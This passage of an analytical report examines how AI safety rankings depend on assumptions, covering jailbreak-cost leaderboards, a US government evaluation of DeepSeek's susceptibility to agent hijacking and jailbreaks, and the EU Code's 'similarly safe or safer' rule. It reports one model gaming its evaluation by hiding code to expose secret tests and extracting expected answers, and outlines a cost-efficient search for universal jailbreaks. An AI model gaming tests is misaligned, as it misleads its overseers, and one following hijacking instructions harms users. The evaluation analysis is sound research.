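Grok had the weakest safeguards and Gemini the next weakest, whether an expert or a random search chose the jailbreaks. The expert found 1.7 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, a smaller gap than in the random search, which found 3.5 times as many.

The dollar cost of an attack also depends on the developer's prices. If Google doubled its price per query, Gemini would cost twice as much to attack without being any safer. But prices do not explain this ranking, because the random search needed an average of 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and 56 for Gemini.

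Timm and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the remaining candidates on about 100 requests. The expected cost is roughly the price per attempt multiplied by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts per candidate. Near-duplicate jailbreaks raise this cost, because it is harder to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten separate ideas. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost of skipping the screening and testing every candidate in full.

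| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $719 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | $838 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $925 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | $954 | $6,200 |

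The estimate is over $14,200 in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models therefore tie in biology, so a buyer concerned only about biological weapons cannot rank them by these costs.

### Which orderings held

Timm and colleagues varied the parameters of their cost formula one at a time and compared each model's median cost across the five domains.

| Parameter | Range tested | Median cost for Grok 4.5 | Median cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
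|---|---|---|---|
| Requests used for screening | 0 to 30 | $122 to $925 | $285 to $3,300 |
| Success rate needed to pass the screening | 10% to 85% | $120 to $313 | $325 to $901 |
| Success rate needed to count as universal | 60% to 90% | lower than Gemini's throughout | higher than Grok's throughout |
| Requests used for the full test | 21 to 441 | roughly proportional to the number of requests | roughly proportional to the number of requests |
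| Success rate below which a candidate counts for nothing | not stated | almost no change | almost no change |

Grok was always the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini, and Claude and GPT both cost more. In the two screening tests, Grok's cost varied almost eightfold and Gemini's almost twelvefold, but Gemini's was always 2.3 to 3.6 times Grok's. Most of the change cancels out in a comparison of the two models, but only if both have the same settings. For example, Grok's median cost without screening ($925) is higher than Gemini's with screening ($393).

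This analysis varied how the researchers converted test results into dollars but kept the requests, the judge and the random jailbreaks the same. The expert's jailbreaks, a partial check on the choice of attack, gave the same order. A test without any jailbreak separated the models less clearly. When the researchers repeated each of 180 technical requests ten times, Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT with one each, and Claude with none, so GPT's advantage over Gemini appeared only under attack.

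Timm and colleagues also checked their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, against human labels for 600 responses. It missed 24.7% of harmful responses from Gemini and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, the version before the ranked Grok 4.5. It wrongly flagged 4.6% and 3.0% of their harmless responses, respectively. If the judge's error rates are similar for Grok 4.5, these small differences are unlikely to explain the gap between Grok 4.5 and Gemini. The samples from Claude and GPT contained no harmful responses, so the check could not measure the judge's miss rate for those models. Another reason to measure it is that OpenAI makes both the judge and one of the ranked models.

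In biology the judge missed a third of harmful responses, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and usually fall below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. This may have contributed to the four-way tie, but it probably doesn't fully explain Grok's result, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5.

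The leaderboard cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because their shared figure of $14,200 is a lower bound. The bound depends on how many jailbreaks the researchers tried. If all n attempts fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so more failed attempts would have raised the bound for the same models. Timm and colleagues describe $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, but the formula gives an average. If the expected cost is $14,200, an attacker who spends $1,420 has about a 10% chance of success.

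The bound also applies only to fixed jailbreaks, because the researchers excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They say adaptive attacks cost more but can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Testing them might reveal a difference between Claude and GPT, or show that either is cheaper to attack than the bound implies.

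## The US government's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. The article also quoted a Republican congressman who hoped the findings would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

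### The models and the headline figures

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, mentions 19 benchmarks. Some are public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

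The two main security results concern agent hijacking, or prompt injection, and jailbreaking. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

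The release does not state how many requests or hijacking scenarios CAISI used. This hardly matters for the jailbreak result, because even with only 30 requests, sampling error would be about ten points either way on each rate, and the gap is 86 points. It matters more for hijacking, because the release gives only the ratio between the two rates. A ratio of twelve could mean 12% against 1%, or 96% against 8%. In a test of 100 scenarios, a rate of 1% is a single success, and one more success would halve the ratio to six.

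### Which assumptions could change the gap

| Assumption | Choice behind the headline figures | Likely effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | R1-0528, the most secure of the three | A wider gap |
| American models | Frontier models for hijacking, "reference models" for jailbreaks | A much narrower gap with a poorly protected model |
| Form of the model | DeepSeek's weights without a host's filters | A narrower gap if the host filters requests |
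| Attack | One common technique for jailbreaks | A narrower gap with stronger attacks, and possibly none without a jailbreak |
| Averaging | Not explained in the release | A different hijacking ratio |

CAISI varied the DeepSeek model, the American model and the attacker's aim. According to its full report, gpt-oss was at least as resistant to hijacking as every DeepSeek model, and no American model helped with most of the malicious requests. The release gives no results for a second jailbreak, for DeepSeek's hosted service or for another way of averaging.

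The averages still limit how badly any one American model can have done. If the 8% is an equal average of all four, a single model could have responded to at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three responded to none. That is far below R1-0528's rate, so no choice among these four models could reverse the jailbreak ranking.

The hijacking ratio is harder to interpret. Let D be the rate for R1-0528, and a and b the rates for GPT-5 and Opus 4, the frontier models in that comparison. If CAISI divided D by the American average, then

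D = 12 × (a + b) / 2 = 6(a + b),

and DeepSeek's rate is at least six times that of the more vulnerable American model. If CAISI instead averaged the two ratios, D/a and D/b, a result of 12 could come from ratios of 23 and 1, and DeepSeek would tie with one of its rivals. The full report describes DeepSeek's models as much more likely to follow the instructions than the American pair, which makes a tie unlikely, but the release alone does not rule it out.

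The jailbreak gap could have closed if CAISI had included an American model outside the four, none of which came from Meta. Earlier in 2025 Cisco, which sells security products, tested R1 with 50 random prompts from HarmBench, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported that the model blocked none of them. The attack success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1, according to SecurityWeek, and 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Gizmodo. R1's rate was 74 points higher than o1's but only four points higher than Llama's, a difference of two prompts out of 50, which is well within sampling error.

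The ratio also depends on the choice of attack. Because DeepSeek's hijacking rate cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 12 requires an American rate below about 8%. In Gray Swan's test, ten attempts raised the rate for even the later Claude Opus 4.5 well above 8%, so the ratio would probably be smaller for a persistent attacker, even if DeepSeek remained the easier target.

Cisco found that jailbreaks of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a variant of OpenAI's open-weight model, succeeded 17.55% of the time with a single message and 91.84% of the time over several turns. Another Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), found that all the open-weight models it tested were highly susceptible to multi-turn attacks. The gap between DeepSeek and the American models could also disappear if nobody attempts a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that the later DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct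 harmful request, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

CAISI also accessed the models in different ways. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as hosted services, where the provider can add filters. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between running DeepSeek itself and paying for an American service, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's app.

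It is uncertain how much a filter would help DeepSeek. Anzen Research's self-published audit of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that the provider's filter changed safety estimates several-fold. A change that large could greatly narrow the jailbreak gap CAISI measured. A filter would reverse the gap only if it cut DeepSeek's jailbreak rate from 94% to below 8%.

### The agency's reasons and the critics' case

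President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST gave security and censorship as reasons for concern, and noted that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department, which includes NIST, has an interest in the success of American companies.

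CAISI's wording was more careful than his. MeriTalk quotes a disclaimer that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements have known methodological limitations. The disclaimer is hard to reconcile with a press release that ranks the two countries' models on security.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes AI models without the usual refusals, so he has a stake in how people regard open-weight models with weak safeguards. He objected that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and older American models, and argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards than proprietary ones. Cisco's result for Llama supports that argument, but he was wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since CAISI tested gpt-oss. He also called gpt-oss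 very easy to jailbreak. CAISI, using a single technique, and Cisco, using longer conversations, got different results on that.

Hartford's main complaint was that NIST did not clearly distinguish three situations: using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China; running the weights at home, which sends nothing; and using the model through another company. The distinction matters for privacy but does not answer the hijacking result, because an agent with access to email can send a user's password to an attacker even if the model runs on the user's own computer. He may be right that lower spending on safety training explains DeepSeek's jailbreak result, but that does not show the result is wrong.

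Hartford was right that outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks. Keeping benchmarks private helps stop developers from training models to the test, but readers then have to trust an agency that answers to politicians. He also stressed that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights. NIST's release did not claim there were any, and he was partly responding to rumours that had spread online.

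CAISI has also looked for weaknesses in American products. OpenAI credits it with finding two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with a hijacking attack, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. But the public learned of these flaws from OpenAI's account of a joint project, whereas DeepSeek's appeared in a government ranking.

Independent tests support the direction of the jailbreak result. Cisco's test of R1 and FAR.AI's test of V4 Pro both found weak protection against jailbreaks, and DeepSeek V3 always came last in Zhang's experiment. These tests used different prompts, attacks and versions of DeepSeek from the government's, so they do not confirm the 86-point gap. None repeated the hijacking comparison.

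### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published four more evaluations of Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026, and only one reported hijacking and jailbreak rates.

| Published | Model | Subjects | Hijacking and jailbreak rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, censorship, adoption | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | No |
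| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, agent security, safeguards | Yes |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capability | No |

CAISI varied the language of its censorship test when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% when tested in English. CAISI had added questions to the test since its DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers not to compare Kimi's scores with DeepSeek's.

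CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking. V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but on the suite CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed more like GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed a steady gap between the US and China, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one, and suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda.

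The cost ranking also changed. In 2025, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI said it had excluded American models that were significantly weaker on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for the 2026 comparison.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested security again, with stronger attacks. To test hijacking, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model and used the most effective one for each combination of attacker task and route (an email, a calendar event or a document). It chose the attacks using one set of scenarios and measured them on another, so a lucky result in the first set could not inflate the score. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

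An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model, and CAISI plotted the success rate against the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. The comparison therefore depended on the type of attack, since no American model could have beaten GLM-5.2's score of zero on the public attacks. The tailored test better indicates how a model would fare against a determined attacker, although it covered only one attacker task and one route, with five runs.

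The jailbreak results depended on the subject, which a single jailbreak percentage would have hidden. CAISI gave each model 30 malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit.

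CAISI also disclosed that its security and safeguard tests used the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers without added filters. It warned that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so these scores measure only how easily a person can misuse it through prompts. That limit matters a lot to a government worried about weapons, but much less to a business worried about someone hijacking its email assistant.

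The GLM-5.2 assessment shows error bars and gives the number of cyber requests, but not the number of biology questions or hijacking scenarios. Without the number of scenarios, readers cannot work out how high the true hijacking rate might be when the measured rate is zero. CAISI used AI judges for the jailbreak tests but published no check of their verdicts against human labels.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3's offensive cyber ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes had switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' maximum capability, so the result does not show that K3's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

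By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include checking foreign systems for backdoors and ensuring American dominance of international standards. That month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' security properties could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger would not change hijacking or jailbreak rates unless a tester happened to use the trigger, so a low rate on either test cannot rule out such a backdoor.

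## The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reduces outside scrutiny of a new model if the company can show that it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model that has an accepted safety record. The company can then skip testing by outside evaluators and need not publish a summary of its safety report. ISO 14044, by contrast, requires a panel review for public claims that two products are equal.

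The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its safety chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the EU's AI Act, but noted that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must always assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on these models.

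### What can serve as the reference

Appendix 2.1 of the Code sets three conditions for a "safe reference model":

- The model was on the market before the Code appeared, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.
- The developer making the comparison has enough information about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
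- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

Models released before July 2025 can therefore qualify without any assessment under the Code. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the text titled *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a statement included there, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. This exception is of little use for a flagship model in late 2026, because the new model must be no more capable than its reference model.

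The second condition usually limits a company to its own models. To use another developer's model for comparison, it would need enough information to assess that model fully, including the parameters. OpenAI could not normally use a closed Anthropic model, and even a downloadable model may not come with enough information about its training. Most comparisons will therefore be between two models from the same company, and no competitor will have a commercial reason to dispute the result.

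### The three tests

A new model has to pass three tests in Appendix 2.2 to be labelled "similarly safe or safer". The label applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could have it for biological weapons but not for cyber attacks.

The first test is whether the developer can foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way from the reference model. For example, a new model that can operate laboratory equipment might fail if the reference model can only answer questions, even if their benchmark scores are identical.

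For the second test, the developer runs "light-weight" benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", though the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Low capability counts as evidence of safety in this test. This is reasonable for weapons, because a model that cannot help design one is harmless in that respect even if its safeguards fail.

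Under the third test, which covers everything else, the developer must know of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is higher. A model that is as capable as its reference but easier to jailbreak would pass the second test and should fail this one. However, a developer who has not looked hard for a difference may not know of one. The Code partly addresses this weakness by requiring internal tests of safeguards under attack, even for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

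A new model can easily fail the requirement that all its scores be no higher, even if it is no more capable than the model it is compared with. If the two are equally capable, the new one has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. With ten unrelated benchmarks, the chance that it never scores higher is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Capability benchmarks are usually correlated, which makes passing more likely, but many equally capable models would still fail without some allowance for error. A developer could also improve its chances of passing by running fewer benchmarks, since the Code does not set a minimum number.

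Developers must also allow for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference, by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code does not give a figure. The safety margin covers error in the measured scores, so it can be wide even if the negligible margin limits how much more capable the new model may really be.

If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 between February and September 2026. The six months apply only to the skipped work. If the developer has reason to think its case for the new model's safety no longer holds, it must update its report within a reasonable time, and it must act if the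 risks are no longer acceptable.

### What the label exempts a developer from

| Duty under the Code | Effect of the label |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | Waived for the risk in question |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Waived for the risk in question |
| Update the report on a leading model every six months | Waived if the label covers every identified risk |
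| Publish a summary of the model's report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Waived |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where necessary | Waived if all the company's models have the label |
| Test the model internally, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents | Still applies |
| Send the AI Office a report that justifies the use of the label | Still applies |

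Outside evaluation can be fairly limited. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using five tasks and ten business days of access (METR, 2026). Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR called its work preliminary and did not aim to check compliance with any company threshold. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

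There is a good case for exempting some models, because companies release new versions often and repeating an assessment that is still valid takes up evaluators' time. METR cites limited capacity as one reason it has not measured some well-known models, and its results page has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among them. If outside evaluators can test only some models, they should concentrate on those with new capabilities. Lobbyists went further during the drafting and argued that outside testing should be voluntary, because the AI Act allows either internal or external tests.

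The developer's own comparison determines whether outsiders get to test the model, even though outside testing might reveal a mistake in that comparison. The public may not know that a company has used the label, because the company justifies it in a report to the AI Office that it no longer has to summarise publicly. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, and the interim report it must send before then need not include the justification.

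### Two points lower on 200 tasks

Suppose a new model solves 40% of the tasks in a benchmark and the reference solves 42%, each on its own random sample of 200 tasks. On a literal reading, the new model passes the second test because 40 is less than 42. But the samples are small, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The measured difference, new minus reference, is −2 points. A one-sided 95% upper bound on the true difference is therefore

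−2 + 1.645 × 4.9 ≈ 6 points.

The new model could be about six points more capable than the reference, despite its lower score. A model that was actually five points more capable would still score no higher than the reference in about one comparison in six.

The bound depends on the number of tasks and on whether both models attempt the same ones. Using the same tasks removes the error caused by one sample being harder than the other. For this case, the table assumes that both models solve 30% of the tasks, only the new model solves another 10%, and only the reference model solves another 12%, which again gives scores of 40% and 42%.

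| Test design | Standard error | How much more capable the new model could be |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate tasks for each model | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |
| The same 200 tasks | 3.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 separate tasks for each model | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 2,000 separate tasks for each model | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| The same 2,000 tasks | 1.0 points | Less capable by at least 0.3 points |

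Only the last design supports the claim that the new model is no more capable on this benchmark. A developer using any other design has to argue that the possible increase is too small to matter.

### Non-inferiority testing and the choice of margin

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler drug works about as well as the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test because, as in a life-cycle study, finding no significant difference is not enough. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. They accept the new drug only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

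For the Code, the unwanted outcome is an increase in dangerous capability. If d is the new model's score minus the reference's, SE the standard error and δ the margin, the new model passes when

d + 1.645 × SE < δ.

A non-inferiority test gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because a tiny benchmark has a large standard error and the model will probably fail. If developers only had to find no significant difference, they could pass by running a benchmark of 20 tasks, since almost no difference is significant with so few tasks.

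The margin should depend on how much harm an increase could do. Drug regulators often start from the standard drug's advantage over a placebo and let the new drug lose only part of it. An AI developer could start from the score at which its own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. If that score is 50% and the reference model scores 42%, the developer might allow an increase of at most half the eight-point gap, which gives a margin of four points. The new model in the example would then fail if the two models were tested on separate samples of 200 tasks, where the bound is 6.1 points, but pass if both were tested on the same 200 tasks, where the bound is 3.5. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could choose seven points and pass either way.

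A four-point margin is hard to meet with a light-weight benchmark. If the two models are equally capable, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,900 tasks per model if they attempt different tasks, or about 850 if they attempt the same tasks and exactly one model succeeds on 22% of them. Running that many may be easy for multiple-choice questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours. The calculation covers only sampling error, so the Code's safety margin should be wider than the statistical one.

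Small increases can also add up. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, each three points more capable than the last, and uses each as the reference for the next. With large enough samples, every comparison passes at a margin of four points, but the fifth model scores 57%, well above the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards.

The Code appears to prevent a model that used the exemptions from serving as a reference. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2.2 treats the exempted work as part of that assessment. However, the Code does not state this exclusion outright, and a developer could argue that its model completed every part that applied to it.

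The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's own policy. Experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 in a test of biological risk, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold, but wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that the method would detect a step change in advance. An increase from 8.4 to 15 days would be hard to describe as minor under the Code.

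### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The way evaluators score results can also reverse a comparison. METR summarises a model's capability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three times, treating such attempts differently each time.

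| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Apparent order against "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol is less capable |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol may be more capable |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol may be more capable |

The first row uses METR's standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. The other two rows appear to put Sol above Mythos, but none of the three rows is enough to establish which model ranks higher. The interval in the first row extends well past 16 hours, and the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound, so Mythos could also be above 71 hours. METR did not consider any of its three figures for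 Sol robust. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

OpenAI could not have used this comparison to claim the EU label. It does not have the required information about Mythos, and a time horizon is not a light-weight benchmark. METR needs around 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to measure each time horizon. But the same problem could affect a light-weight benchmark if a company's new model cheats more than its old one.

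Counting cheating as failure may then be the less cautious choice, because it lowers the new model's score and so makes the label easier to get. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and finding hidden tests is itself a skill that could be useful in a cyber attack. But counting every cheat as a success would overstate the model's ability to do the work. A developer could address both problems by checking that the new model passes under either rule. The model might also fail the third test, because a marked increase in cheating could count as a known difference in its tendencies.

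METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post because it drew on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control, so an agreement that lets the developer block publication might not meet its standard.

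### How modelling choices change a time horizon

Even without cheating, a time horizon depends on many assumptions. In March, METR (2026) published a sensitivity analysis of its own method. The method fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β determines how fast the success probability falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but about 70 minutes at 80%.

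When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more success on very long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. A model can therefore get a lower score by performing better, which would be a serious fault in a benchmark used for the EU label.

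| Assumption | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 12 hours |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40% but changed most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, so the drop would not cancel out in a comparison. It came almost entirely from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspected that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

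The adjustment for task lengths is the most uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The March analysis put the likely reduction for leading models at around 30% but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Most of its alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which often span a factor of two in either direction. In January, one of the original research's main authors had already warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

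In November METR published a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Changes like this matter for the Code because it requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art. When a better benchmark replaces an old one, a developer cannot compare a new model's score with the reference model's old score, and has to test the reference model again on the new benchmark.

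### Whether developers must vary the test conditions

The Code does not explicitly require a sensitivity analysis for the label, but it comes close to requiring one. Appendix 2.2 requires developers to run the light-weight benchmarks "pursuant to Measure 3.2", the Code's general rule on evaluations. That rule refers to Appendix 3, which requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines internal validity as the results being as accurate as scientifically possible and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them.

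The glossary then gives examples of how a developer may show internal validity. These include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, and re-running an evaluation several times while varying, for example, the strength of the prompts or the safeguards. Because these are only examples, a developer could satisfy the rule with a large sample and careful checks of the outputs, without ever testing whether another prompt or scoring rule would make the new model look more capable than the reference.

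The Code elsewhere exempts "lighter-touch" evaluations from Appendix 3, but those are routine checks during a model's development. The explicit reference to Measure 3.2 makes it hard for a developer to argue that the benchmarks behind the label are also exempt from even these requirements.

The AI Office can check how rigorous a comparison was. The developer's report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, how the developer scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. It could recalculate the scores under another rule if it had enough samples and staff, but it would need new tests to find out how the models would have responded to a different set of prompts. The chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

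## Whether sensitivity analysis should be required for AI safety comparisons

A requirement modelled on the life-cycle standards would apply to anyone who publicly claims that one AI model is as safe as or safer than another. They would have to publish the assumptions behind the comparison, vary the influential ones, and report any break-even point, where the ranking of the two models reverses. ISO 14044 already requires the first two steps for public comparisons of products, but not the third.

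An assumption is influential if a plausible change in it could alter how the models rank. Claimants can't always tell in advance which assumptions are influential, so they would start from a standard list: the models' versions and settings, the prompts, the judge, the attack budget and the scoring rule. They would apply each change to both models, then look more closely at any that narrow the gap between them.

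The requirement would apply to leaderboards, government rankings, and developers that call a new model their safest yet, because that claim ranks the model above its predecessors. It would not apply to a company that compares models privately before buying one, or to a researcher who reports a single serious flaw without ranking anything.

### Existing proposals for reporting AI tests

Several researchers have proposed parts of this duty, drawing their analogies mainly from medicine. Chouldechova and colleagues liken attack success rates to survival rates in clinical trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines for clinical trials, and preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

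Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that would support the conclusion, check that the prompts ask for something harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method. The last recommendation matters most for a ranking. In one case they cite, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

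Li and colleagues propose that every new safety benchmark for AI agents report eight things:

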